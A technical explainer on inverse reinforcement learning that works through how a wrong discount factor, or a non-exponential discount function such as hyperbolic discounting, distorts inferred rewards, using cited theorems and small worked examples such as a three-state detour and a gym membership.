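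For the demonstrator with rewards of 0 and 2, the correction turns the 2 into 1.98, which doesn't change the agent's preference. For the demonstrator with rewards of 95 and −98, it turns −98 into about −96.98. At a discount factor of 0.96, that raises the value of the detour from 0.92 to 1.9, above the direct route's value of 1. The correction is about 1% of the individual rewards in both cases, but in the second case the agent's preference depends on the small difference left after two large rewards nearly cancel.

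## When does a small error in the discount factor cause only a small error in the reward?

A slightly wrong discount factor can lead a learner to a very bad reward only if the learner is free to choose very large rewards that nearly cancel each other. The harm therefore depends on what limits the learner's choice. Under maximum causal entropy, one formula gives every reward that fits the observed behaviour and separates out the part that a wrong γ distorts.

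### Every reward that fits a policy

Let V(s) be the soft value of state s, meaning the discounted reward and entropy bonus that the agent can expect from s onwards. The agent's policy satisfies

α log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

A learner that assumes γ_A can solve this for the reward:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ_A E[V(s′)]

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that V in this formula can be any function of the state. For each choice of V, exactly one reward makes π optimal and has V as its soft values. This freedom exists because the policy contains less information than the reward. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward consists of |S|·|A| numbers, but the policy provides only |S|·(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one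 for each state.

### What a wrong discount factor adds

Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows γ. The calculation below extends their formula to a learner that uses the wrong γ, and is not a result from their paper.

Suppose the learner assumes γ_A and settles on some V. Compare its reward with the one that the same V would give under the demonstrator's γ_D:

[α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ_A E[V(s′)]] − [α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ_D E[V(s′)]] = (γ_D − γ_A) E[V(s′)]

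The second bracket fits the behaviour under the demonstrator's discount factor, γ_D, so it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does under γ_D. The learner's reward equals this bracket plus a distortion of (γ_D − γ_A) E[V(s′)]. If |V| has a fixed bound, halving the gap between the discount factors halves the largest possible distortion. If V is unconstrained, the distortion can be arbitrarily large, which is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem.

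In the three-state example, the demonstrator has α = 1 and γ_D = 0.95, and takes the detour 71% of the time because its value is 0.9 higher than the direct route's. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.96 and, to keep the example simple, is given that the direct route's value is 1. The agent has only one action at s₁, so V(s₁) is the reward for leaving s₁. To explain the 71%, the learner must infer a reward of 1.9 − 0.96·V(s₁) for entering s₁.

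| V(s₁), the reward for leaving | Reward for entering | Detour at 0.96 | Detour at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 1.9 | 1.88 |
| 90 | −84.5 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 102 | −96.02 | 1.9 | 0.88 |

All four rows predict the same behaviour. If the learner keeps the reward for leaving at its true value of 2, it infers a reward of −0.02 for entering and ranks the routes correctly. If it sets the reward for leaving to 102, it infers −96.02 for entering and ranks the routes backwards. The ranking flips at 90, which is 45 times the largest true reward.

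The first row has no distortion. Setting V to zero in every state gives r(s, a) = α log π(a | s), which does not contain γ and so fits the behaviour under every discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts its algorithm from this reward. Because this reward also fits under γ_D, a learner can return a reward that ranks policies perfectly under γ_D without knowing γ_D, although computing the ranking still requires γ_D.

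This solution has limited use because log π only restates the behaviour as a reward. Suppose the agent could receive a reward of 1 for ending its journey at s₁. Moving on brings 2 under the true reward, so the agent should decline, but it brings 0 under log π, so the agent should accept. The learner can rank policies in the same environment under γ_D with a V of moderate size, but it needs the correct V to predict what the agent would do in a changed environment.

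### How large the distortion can get

If no reward is larger than R_max in either direction, then V is at most R_max/(1−γ_A), leaving out the entropy bonus. The distortion is then at most

|γ_D − γ_A| · R_max / (1 − γ_A)

Leaving out the bonus does no harm if every state has the same number of actions. The bonus then shifts the whole range of possible values by a constant, and adding a constant to V never changes the ranking of policies.

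A small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the reward when the relative error in the effective horizon is small. Each reward is distorted by at most R_max · |1 − H_A/H_D|, where H_A and H_D are the assumed and true horizons. At γ_A = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor distorts each reward by at most 10% of R_max. At γ_A = 0.99, the same error can produce a distortion as large as R_max, because discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99 correspond to horizons of 50 and 100 steps.

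A learner that enforces a limit on rewards needs to set it above the true maximum. The true reward usually doesn't fit the behaviour under the wrong γ, and a limit set exactly at the true maximum may exclude every reward that does. Raising the limit by |γ_D − γ_A| · R_max/(1−γ_D) is enough, because the reward that uses the demonstrator's own V fits the behaviour and always lies within that distance of the true reward.

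Skalse and Abate show that a small distortion guarantees a small STARC distance only if the change in the reward is also small relative to the length of the true reward after the first standardising step. In the example, a distortion of 0.02 does not reverse the preference because the detour is ahead by 0.9. If the direct route gave 1.89 instead of 1, the detour would be ahead by only 0.01, and the same distortion would reverse the preference.

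If γ_E = γ_A, the learner's V has no effect on the ranking, and the distortion has size |γ_A − γ_D| · |E[V_D(s′)]|, where V_D is the demonstrator's true value function. If the demonstrator's true rewards are bounded, a small gap between γ_A and γ_D therefore causes only a small distortion.

### Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's guarantee

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies wrong models of human behaviour in general. It assumes the reward is known except for some parameters θ, such as the value of the goal in a navigation task. The learner has a model π̃ of how people act for each θ, and it picks the θ̃ that makes the observed actions most probable. The person actually follows a different policy π*, with true parameters θ*. The reward error is the squared Euclidean distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖². The model error is the Kullback–Leibler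 (KL) divergence between π* and π̃, which is zero if the two policies agree and grows as π̃ gets worse at predicting what the person does.

Their first theorem is a negative result for any environment with continuous actions, any model and any dataset. However small the permitted model error, some human policy stays within it in every state and for every θ, and makes the observed actions the most likely ones, but leads the learner to an estimate far from the truth. The proof picks a θ* far from θ̃ and changes the human policy only under θ*, by raising the probability density in tiny intervals around the actions in the dataset. The intervals are so narrow that the KL divergence hardly changes. But maximum likelihood depends only on the density at the observed actions, so the change determines which θ fits best. In the theorem, the squared error is above half of the largest possible squared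 distance. That constant is slightly too large, because an estimate in the middle of a range is only half the range from either end, so its squared error is at most a quarter of the largest possible squared distance.

Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to match the particular data the learner happens to collect. A wrong discount factor instead shifts the probabilities of all actions smoothly, so this theorem gives no particular reason to worry about it.

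Their second theorem is positive, and it requires strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability, as a function of θ, must curve downwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. Formally, there is a constant c > 0 such that for all θ and θ′

log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + ∇log π(a | s; θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

If both π* and π̃ satisfy this, then

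E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The average on the right runs over the states that the person visits, with the true θ* in both policies.

With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof that needs the assumption only for the learner's model. The average log-likelihood is highest at θ̃, so by the curvature condition it is lower at θ* by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². This drop equals the divergence of the model at θ* from the observed policy, minus the divergence of the model at θ̃ from the same policy. The second divergence is never negative, so the drop is at most the first divergence, which is the model error. Therefore ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is at most 2/c times the model error, as the theorem states.

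The bound that Hong and colleagues call linear is on the squared distance, so dividing the model error by 100 divides the guaranteed distance by only 10.

A corollary applies the theorem to myopia, which they model as a discount factor lower than the learner assumes. If both policies follow maximum causal entropy with α = 1, then

E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)] ≤ 2|A| · R_max · |γ_A − γ_D| / ((1 − γ_A)(1 − γ_D))

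In this expression, R_max · |γ_A − γ_D|/(1−γ_A) is the largest distortion per step, and the factor 1/(1−γ_D) sums it over the demonstrator's horizon. Together, the theorem and the corollary guarantee that the expected reward error goes to zero as |γ_A − γ_D| does.

The corollary's bound is too loose to be of practical use. In the three-state example, with two actions and a largest reward of 2, it bounds the divergence by 40, while the actual divergence at s₀ is about 0.00004. Near γ = 0.95, the bound falls below 1 only for gaps between the discount factors smaller than about 0.0003. The corollary does establish continuity for reward classes that satisfy the assumptions.

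### Are the assumptions reasonable?

Skalse and Abate object to Euclidean distance because it does not reflect how rewards rank policies. This objection is weaker when only a few parameters are unknown. If the learner knows how noisy the person's choices are, the behaviour determines the scale of the reward, so an error of 0.1 in a goal reward of 3 has a definite meaning. That error can still reverse any preference that depends on a difference of less than 0.1. Hong and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because people may use an inferred reward in environments that nobody knows in advance, and some environments would magnify any disagreement with the true reward. That is a fair reason not to guarantee good performance, but it leaves users to work out how much a given parameter error would reduce performance.

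The uniqueness assumption is a bigger problem. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one θ fits the data best, and they describe identifiability as orthogonal to their subject. Skalse and Abate reply that most real cases violate the assumption. When the discount factor is wrong, the two subjects are connected, because the distortion is the gap multiplied by V, and behaviour does not determine V. Assuming uniqueness removes this ambiguity in V, which is the source of the problem.

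Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity opaque and complain that nobody has examined when it holds. Hong and colleagues explain intuitively that once an action has become less attractive as a parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again. They give a counterexample on a 3×3 grid, where moving up is the best action if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

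The condition becomes clearer if one averages the inequality over the actions, weighted by their probabilities under θ. The gradient term drops out because the probabilities always add up to 1, and what remains is

KL(π(· | s; θ) ‖ π(· | s; θ′)) ≥ (c/2) ‖θ − θ′‖²

Any two different rewards in the class must therefore lead to measurably different behaviour, so the class cannot contain two rewards that differ by potential shaping under the learner's γ. In the three-state example, the condition fails when both detour rewards are unknown. Taken literally, it fails even when only one is unknown, because it must hold in every state and the agent has no choice at s₁. This second failure does not affect the proof, which requires the curvature only on average over the data.

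Skalse and Abate derive a similar condition. They prove that a model is robust to small errors in the observed policy exactly when it is "separating", meaning that rewards far apart always lead to policies far apart. The two papers are consistent because Theorem 4 depends on pairs of distant rewards that produce the same behaviour, and Hong and colleagues' assumptions exclude such pairs. Neither paper shows that human preferences belong to a class without such pairs. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without noticing.

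### Limiting V with a prior

A small error in γ is again a small problem if the learner considers huge rewards improbable. Suppose that, before seeing any behaviour, the learner in the three-state example treats the two detour rewards as independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. It then observes the 71% and assumes γ_A = 0.96. The ranking reverses if the reward for leaving s₁ exceeds 90, to which the learner assigns a probability of about 11%. If it assumes γ_A = 0.951 instead, the ranking reverses only if that reward exceeds 900, and the probability is practically zero.

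Skalse and Abate describe a general version of this idea. If a set of rewards contains the true one with probability 1 − δ, and the learner's model is ε-robust on this set, then a learner that always returns a reward from the set, if one fits, makes an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They point out that it is difficult to ensure that the true reward is in the set. Some people have large rewards that nearly cancel, such as a patient who accepts a gruelling treatment for a long remission. A prior that favours small rewards would lead the learner to infer that both the suffering and the benefit are mild.

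Preferring sparse rewards, with as few non-zero entries as possible, does not always determine a unique reward. In the example, the learner could set the reward for entering s₁ to 0 and infer 1.98 for leaving, or set the reward for leaving to 0 and infer 1.9 for entering. Both solutions are equally sparse and rank the routes correctly at a discount factor of 0.95, but the first implies that the agent likes what comes after s₁, while the second implies that it likes reaching s₁.

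In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) similarly look for a time-varying reward that fits the observed behavior and changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm assumes the discount factor is known. If the assumed value is wrong and the task lasts three or more steps, generally no constant reward fits behavior that a constant reward produced, so the algorithm may infer changes in the reward that never happened.

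### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another restriction is to assume that the reward depends only on where the agent is and not on what it does there. Cao and colleagues show what this adds. Comparing two actions a and b in the same state eliminates the reward:

α [log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)] = γ_A · (E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b])

If the environment offers enough choices, these equations determine V up to a constant. The discount factor appears only as a multiplier of V, so a learner with the wrong γ_A infers the demonstrator's V_D multiplied by γ_D/γ_A. Inserting this into the formula for the reward (again a step beyond their paper) shows that the inferred reward differs from the true one by

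(γ_D/γ_A − 1) · V_D(s)

plus a constant. For 0.95 and 0.96, that is about 1% of V_D(s). The error now shrinks steadily with the gap. With a long horizon it can still be serious, because at γ_D = 0.99 a state's value may be 100 times the largest reward, and 1% of it is then as large as that reward.

Cao and colleagues call two states linked if, from some third state, one action leads to the first and another action leads to the second. With deterministic transitions, the behaviour determines a state-only reward, up to a constant, exactly when chains of such links connect all states. Suppose that everyone who enters s₁ must next pass through a second stop on the way to s₂, and that no other route leads to the second stop. The second stop is then not linked to any other state. Adding −96 to the reward at s₁ and 100 to the reward at the second stop makes no difference to the behaviour at γ =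 0.96, since −96 + 0.96 × 100 = 0. At γ = 0.95 the sum is −1, and multiplying both numbers by the same factor can make it arbitrarily large. In such an environment, a small error in γ can therefore cause a large error in the reward even when the reward is restricted to depend only on the state.

If the true reward depends on actions, the equations usually have no solution, because they outnumber the unknowns. The learner can then tell that a state-only reward doesn't fit, and Cao and colleagues suggest using the V that comes closest to solving the equations. In a small environment, a state-only reward may fit anyway, and the learner then attributes the penalty for an action to the state it leads to. For example, if a traveller avoids a town because the road is bad, the learner infers that the traveller dislikes the town. The learner can't detect a wrong γ in the same way, because if the true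 reward is state-only, the equations can be solved for any positive γ_A.

### Fixing the reward of a reference action

Economists usually set the reward of their anchor, or reference action, a₀ to zero in every state. The formula for the fitting rewards then becomes an equation for V:

V(s) = −α log π(a₀ | s) + γ_A E[V(s′) | s, a₀]

Its solution is the discounted sum of −α log π(a₀ | s) along the path of an agent that always takes a₀. If the demonstrator takes a₀ at least 5% of the time in every state, each term is at most about 3α, and V lies between 0 and 3α/(1−γ_A). This bound comes from the observed behaviour, so it holds even if the true reward of a₀ is not zero. For ranking policies in the same environment under γ_D, the distortion therefore stays proportional to the gap between γ_A and γ_D even if that reward is wrongly assumed to be zero.

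Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a general test. A convention that selects one of several equivalent solutions is harmless for a given question only if all of these solutions give the same answer. The ranking of policies under γ_A passes this test, but the ranking under any other discount factor fails it and so depends on the convention. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) points out that the data cannot refute the zero without further restrictions.

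Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that wrongly setting part of the reward to zero can distort predictions even when the discount factor is right. In their simulated market, firms decide whether to enter and when to leave. An analyst who sets the fixed costs of operating to zero overestimates profits, and must then infer high entry costs and high scrap values to explain why firms don't enter more often. This model fits the observed choices perfectly, but it exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs, because firms in the model find it profitable to enter and leave repeatedly. If the analyst sets the scrap value to zero instead, the inferred entry costs can be negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy may go in the wrong direction.

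Some predictions remain correct even when an unknown quantity is wrongly set to zero. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), Aguirregabiria and Suzuki showed in 2014 that setting the quantity to zero by convention introduces no bias if the policy under study adds a known amount to profits. A subsidy paid as a percentage of a cost that the analyst had to infer fails this condition, because the amount it adds is not known.

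### Measuring V or guarding against the worst case

Outside data can sometimes replace the convention. An earlier study of American farmers' decisions to plant crops had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined its model using the resale price of farmland as a measure of V, since a buyer pays for the land's future returns, and rejected the assumption that those costs were zero. The old and new models predicted the same long-run response to crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to an increase in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax.

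A second group of demonstrators can also reveal V. Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same reward but different known discount factors determine the reward up to a constant, provided the environment is varied enough. In the three-state example, the detour is worth 1.9 to an agent with γ = 0.95 and 1.8 to one with γ = 0.9. Dividing this difference of 0.1 by the difference of 0.05 between the discount factors gives the correct reward of 2 for leaving s₁. But a learner that mistakes 0.95 for 0.96 divides by 0.06 and gets 1.67. The method prevents unlimited errors, but an error of 0.01 in one discount factor still changes this reward by 17%, and the effect grows as the two discount factors get closer.

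A learner with no further information can consider all the rewards that fit the data and choose the policy, or other output, whose largest possible loss is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose this approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They also compute that loss, so users can see whether the data are good enough for their purpose. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without some such limit, the three-state learner's worst-case loss under γ_D would be unlimited whichever route it chose, because some rewards that fit the data make the detour arbitrarily good at a discount factor of 0.95 and others make it arbitrarily bad.

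The guarantee also requires the true reward to be among those that fit, and a wrong discount factor usually violates this requirement. With a discount factor of 0.96, the demonstrator's true rewards of 0 and 2 give the detour an advantage of 0.92, whereas the observed behaviour implies an advantage of 0.9. The learner could restore the guarantee by including every reward that fits under some discount factor in a plausible range, but enlarging the set may raise the worst-case loss and cannot lower it.

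## What changes if the person does not discount exponentially?

A person may not discount by a constant factor at all, in which case any value of γ the learner assumes is wrong. Much behavioural research describes people as discounting steeply over short delays and more gently over longer ones, which no single factor per step can reproduce. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines what an observer can learn from such an agent.

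A discount function d can replace γ. A reward t steps away gets the weight d(t), which is between 0 and 1, and an immediate reward has weight d(0) = 1. Three main examples are exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting and bounded planning, in which the agent counts rewards up to n steps ahead in full and ignores later ones.

| Discount function | d(0) | d(1) | d(2) | d(9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
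| Exponential, γᵗ with γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+kt) with k = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Bounded planning with n = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Preferences that change as time passes

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on training agents with general discount functions, uses the example of a choice between $1 at time t and $1.10 one step later. An exponential discounter makes the same choice for every t. A hyperbolic discounter with weights 1/(1+t) takes the dollar if it is available now, because $1.10 a step away is worth only $0.55. If the dollar is more than nine steps away, it prefers to wait for the $1.10. As the date approaches, it switches to preferring the dollar, although the rewards are the same.

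Exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals. Robert Strotz proved this in 1955, and *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for discrete time steps. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a smaller reward after t steps and a larger one after t + 1 steps. The smaller reward divided by the larger one must equal d(t+1)/d(t). One step later, the delays are t − 1 and t, and the agent is still indifferent only if d(t)/d(t−1) is the same number. Consistency for every pair of rewards therefore requires the same ratio at every delay. If we call that ratio γ, then d(t) = γᵗ.

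The proof assumes that the weight depends only on the delay. Lattimore and Hutter also let it depend on the agent's age, which makes other agents consistent too, such as one that gives full weight to everything before a fixed date and none to anything after. Skalse and Abate's discount functions depend only on delay.

Time-inconsistent planning can lose an agent all of its reward. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a one-time reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. A planner that looks only one step ahead always finds a larger reward at the next step, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter eventually takes the reward.

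### Resolute, naïve and sophisticated agents

Skalse and Abate's main example is a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefit that follows 30. Going home is worth 0 and ends the episode. The person discounts with 1/(1+t).

| Plan | Value before buying | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without buying | 0 | |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
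| Buy, exercise, enjoy the benefit | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

At the start, the best plan is to buy the membership and exercise. Once the person owns the membership, exercising is worth −1 and going home is worth 0. Because the best choice changes, "optimal behaviour" no longer has a single meaning, so Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent.

A resolute agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.

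A naïve agent does not anticipate that its preferences will change. It makes the plan that is best by its current preferences, takes the first step, and then plans again. It buys the membership and goes home, the worst of the three outcomes by its original preferences.

A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction. It foresees that it would not exercise, so it never buys.

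With exponential discounting, all three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality. Under other forms of discounting, they can lead to different behaviour from the same reward and discount function d, so a learner has to assume the right kind of agent as well as the right d. Skalse and Abate do not try to settle which kind describes people best.

A resolute agent's behaviour has to depend on how much time has passed, while naïve and sophisticated agents can follow a rule that depends only on the current state. Suppose an agent with weights 1/(1+t) can take 2 at once or 3 one step later. At the start it takes the 2, because the 3 is worth only 1.5. If it first reaches this choice after two steps, the options are worth 2/3 and 3/4 from the starting point, so a resolute agent waits for the 3. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, a training method that accounts for elapsed time reached high returns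 faster than an earlier method that does not.

Ties cause a different complication for sophisticated agents. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later is indifferent, since 2/2 = 1. But one step earlier, the two options were worth 1/2 and 2/3, so the earlier self cares how the later self breaks the tie. Skalse and Abate assume that the agent chooses between tied actions with equal probability, which gives every action a unique value.

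### Noisy versions of the three agents

To turn the definitions into behavioural models, Skalse and Abate apply the Boltzmann formula to an action value suited to each agent:

- Naïve: Q_N(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the value of the best plan from the next state, with weights d(1), d(2) and so on.
- Sophisticated: Q_S(s, a) uses the same weights, but counts what the agent will actually do from the next state, leaving out the noise in its later choices.
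- Resolute: Q_R(s, t, a) weights the immediate reward by d(t) and the best later rewards by d(t+1), d(t+2) and so on, where t is the time already passed.

(The published formula for Q_R omits the d(t) on the immediate reward. Taken literally, it would make the resolute gym member go home.) With β = 1, the models predict the following behaviour in the gym example:

| Agent | Buys the membership | Exercises after buying |
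|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-naïve | 73% | 27% |
| Boltzmann-sophisticated | 27% | 27% |
| Boltzmann-resolute | 73% | 88% |

As with exponential discounting, behaviour reveals only the differences between action values within a state. Two rewards therefore lead to the same Boltzmann-naïve policy exactly when

Q_N,₂(s, a) = Q_N,₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some potential Φ. Skalse and Abate call this relation naïve potential shaping, and define sophisticated potential shaping in the same way with Q_S. They prove that in episodic environments, where every policy reaches the end within a fixed number of steps, a Boltzmann-naïve policy determines the reward up to naïve shaping and a Boltzmann-sophisticated policy determines it up to sophisticated shaping. They also prove that for every reward and every potential Φ, some shaped reward exists.

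Unlike ordinary shaping, these versions have no simple formula such as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). That formula relies on the Bellman equation, in which today's value of tomorrow's state is γ times the value that state will have tomorrow. A hyperbolic discounter will weigh the same future rewards in different proportions tomorrow, so no such recursion holds. The shaped reward has to be computed by backward induction, which starts at the end of the episode and works towards the beginning, choosing each reward so that the action has the required value.

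In the gym example with a naïve agent, take a potential of 30 at the last state, zero elsewhere, and leave both rewards for going home at 0:

1. The benefit changes from 30 to 0.
2. Exercising must still have an action value of −1. With no benefit to follow, its reward must be −1 instead of −16.
3. Buying must still have an action value of 1. The best plan after buying is now to go home, which is worth 0, so the reward for buying must be 1 instead of −1.

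A naïve agent with these rewards also buys 73% of the time and exercises 27% of the time. Under the true reward, the person wants to get fit but keeps putting it off, whereas under the shaped reward they like having a membership and mildly dislike exercise. No amount of data on this person's behaviour in this environment can distinguish the two rewards, even if the observer knows that the person is naïve and discounts with 1/(1+t).

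The corresponding calculation for a sophisticated agent gives −1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefit. Here the misleading explanation is that the person dislikes everything about the gym.

Skalse and Abate have no such characterisation for resolute agents. These agents' action values depend on time but the reward does not, so a potential that works at one time may be impossible to produce at another.

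### When somebody else uses the reward

This ambiguity matters when somebody uses the reward with a different discount function, as most planning software would, but not when predicting what the same agent will do in the same environment. At γ = 0.9, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 under the true gym reward, so a planner should recommend it. Given the shaped reward for the naïve agent, the planner instead recommends buying and going home, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

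Skalse and Abate's Theorems 8 and 9 generalise the problem. Let d₁ be the discount function of the observed agent and d₂ the one that somebody later uses with the inferred reward. Theorem 9 applies to any episodic environment in which some action affects the chance of reaching some non-terminal state next. If

d₁(1)/d₁(0) ≠ d₂(1)/d₂(0)

then for every true reward R₁ there is another reward R₂ that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but different behaviour under d₂. If d₁(1) differs from γ, there is also an R₂ whose optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ differ from those of R₁.

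Since d(0) is always 1, the condition compares only the weights that the two discount functions give to a reward one step away. The proof works like the one for a wrong γ, with d₁(1) in place of γ. It adds x to every reward for entering some state that the agent can choose to enter, and subtracts x/d₁(1) from every reward for leaving that state. These changes cancel for the observed agent, but under d₂ they change the value of entering the state by x · (1 − d₂(1)/d₁(1)), which can be arbitrarily large in either direction depending on x.

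In the gym example, d₁(1) = 0.5. If x = 20 for the state after buying, the rewards become 19 for buying, −56 for exercising and −40 for going home from the gym. To the person deciding whether to buy, the full plan is still worth 19 − 28 + 10 = 1. At γ = 0.9, the plan is worth 19 − 50.4 + 24.3 = −7.1, and the best policy is never to buy.

If γ = 0.5, the weights at one step agree, so Theorem 9 does not apply. Theorem 8 still does, because 1/(1+t) and 0.5ᵗ differ at two steps, where the weights are 1/3 and 1/4. Under Theorem 8, if d₁ and d₂ differ at any delay that can occur with the given number of states, some environment has the same kind of ambiguity. The environment in the proof gives the agent a single choice between stopping at once and walking down a corridor. Adding x to the reward for stopping and 3x to the reward two steps down the corridor does not change the hyperbolic agent's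 choice, since 3x/3 = x. At γ = 0.5, stopping gains x but the corridor gains only 3x/4, so a large enough x reverses any preference for the corridor.

A planner therefore cannot avoid the problem by using the γ that best fits the person's hyperbolic curve. A γ that matches the curve well at one delay will not match it at others, and the mismatch will show up in some environment.

### Is the exponential planner's answer the right one?

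Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL cannot infer enough about the reward "to identify the correct optimal policy". For a person with time-inconsistent preferences, calling the exponential planner's policy correct is a substantive choice, because the person may disagree with that policy at some point in time.

One of their appendix results gives some support for it. If one policy collects more total undiscounted reward than another, a hyperbolic discounter who looks at the task from far enough in advance will prefer that policy, and so will an exponential discounter whose γ is close enough to 1. In the gym example, the undiscounted total for exercising is 13, so the person would choose to exercise if asked long before. A patient planner therefore agrees with what the person prefers well in advance, which is a good reason to use one if that preference is the one that should count.

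The ambiguity remains even if exponential discounting is not the standard. Suppose the goal is to help the naïve gym member do what a resolute version of them would do with the same discount function, 1/(1+t). Under the true reward, the resolute person buys and exercises. Under the shaped reward, with 1 for buying and −1 for exercising, they buy and go home. The two theorems do not cover this case, because d₁ and d₂ are equal, but the cause is similar, since a naïve person's decision to buy shows how much the best plan is worth to them but not which plan that is.

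### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems guarantee that a bad alternative reward exists, but they don't establish how much a planner would lose by using it or how likely an algorithm is to return it. If d₁(1) and d₂(1) are almost equal, the construction in Theorem 9 requires a very large x, just as a tiny error in γ requires a very large potential, so limiting the size of rewards would help. Such limits help much less in the gym example, where the misleading rewards of 1, −1 and 0 are smaller than the true ones.

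Other restrictions on the reward can remove the problem entirely. Skalse's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes an environment where every episode ends after two steps, only the second step gives a reward, and that reward depends only on the state reached by the first action. A wrong γ then has the same effect as a wrong temperature, which is harmless. The same holds for any discount function with d(1) > 0, because only the first action affects the reward, which always arrives one step later.

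Theorem 9 is also too strong for resolute agents. Its proof works through the naïve case and extends it to resolute agents by analogy, but for them the rewards of x and −x/d₁(1) cancel only when the choice comes at the start. If the choice comes one step later, the discounted rewards add up to x/2 − 2x/3 = −x/6 for a resolute agent with weights 1/(1+t). An observer who watches such an agent face the same choice at both times can therefore detect the difference. In a small environment where the only choice is whether to pass through one intermediate state, those two observations determine everything that matters for the choice under any discount function.

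The restriction to episodic tasks is needed because the hyperbolic weights (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) add up to infinity, so an endless stream of rewards has no finite value. Some of the results extend to tasks that are certain to end but have no fixed time limit, such as flipping a coin until it lands heads. In one such task, a sophisticated agent can take a reward of 1 and almost certainly face the same choice again, or set out on a long path to a reward of 100, which is worth about 3.3 from the start. If the agent expects to set out next time, delaying to take the 1 first is worth about 4.1, so it delays. If it expects to delay every time, delaying is worth only about 3.0, so it sets out. Neither rule is the best response to itself, and every sophisticated policy in this task has to randomise.

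### Ambiguity and misspecification

The theorems assume that the learner has the right model of the agent, including its discount function. The true reward then always fits the agent's behavior, but other rewards do too. If the learner assumes a different discount function from the one the agent uses, the model is misspecified, and the true reward may not be among the rewards that fit.

Suppose a learner watches the naïve gym member but assumes exponential discounting with γ_A = 0.9. The true reward then predicts that members almost always exercise, which does not fit their behavior. To explain why only 27% exercise, the learner must infer that exercising and its benefit together are worth 1 less than going home. To explain why 73% buy, it must then infer that buying is worth 1 more than not buying, even for someone who goes straight home. Every reward that fits therefore makes buying and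 going home the best policy. The same reasoning applies at any value of γ_A, so no exponential discount factor leads this learner to conclude that the person wants to exercise.

The sophisticated gym member can instead be mistaken for a consistent but very impatient person, because exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 and the true rewards predicts exactly the same 27% and 27%.

Skalse and Abate leave the general study of misspecified discount functions to future work. The closest result comes from an economics paper, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025), which studies sophisticated agents who discount exponentially but also multiply all future rewards by an extra factor for present bias. The paper sets the utility of a reference action to zero and proves that, for any present-bias factor and discount factor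 the analyst assumes, exactly one set of utilities fits the observed choices. An analyst who wrongly assumes no present bias will therefore fit the choices perfectly and cannot detect the mistake from the data. The theorem does not measure how far the resulting utilities are from the true ones.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers other kinds of imperfect demonstrators, namely people who are slightly mistaken about the objective or noisier than the learner assumes. It requires that some reward close to the true one explain their behaviour in every environment considered. The naïve gym member does not meet this requirement at γ_A = 0.9, because exercising and its benefit are together worth 11 under the true reward and −1 under every reward that fits the member's behaviour.

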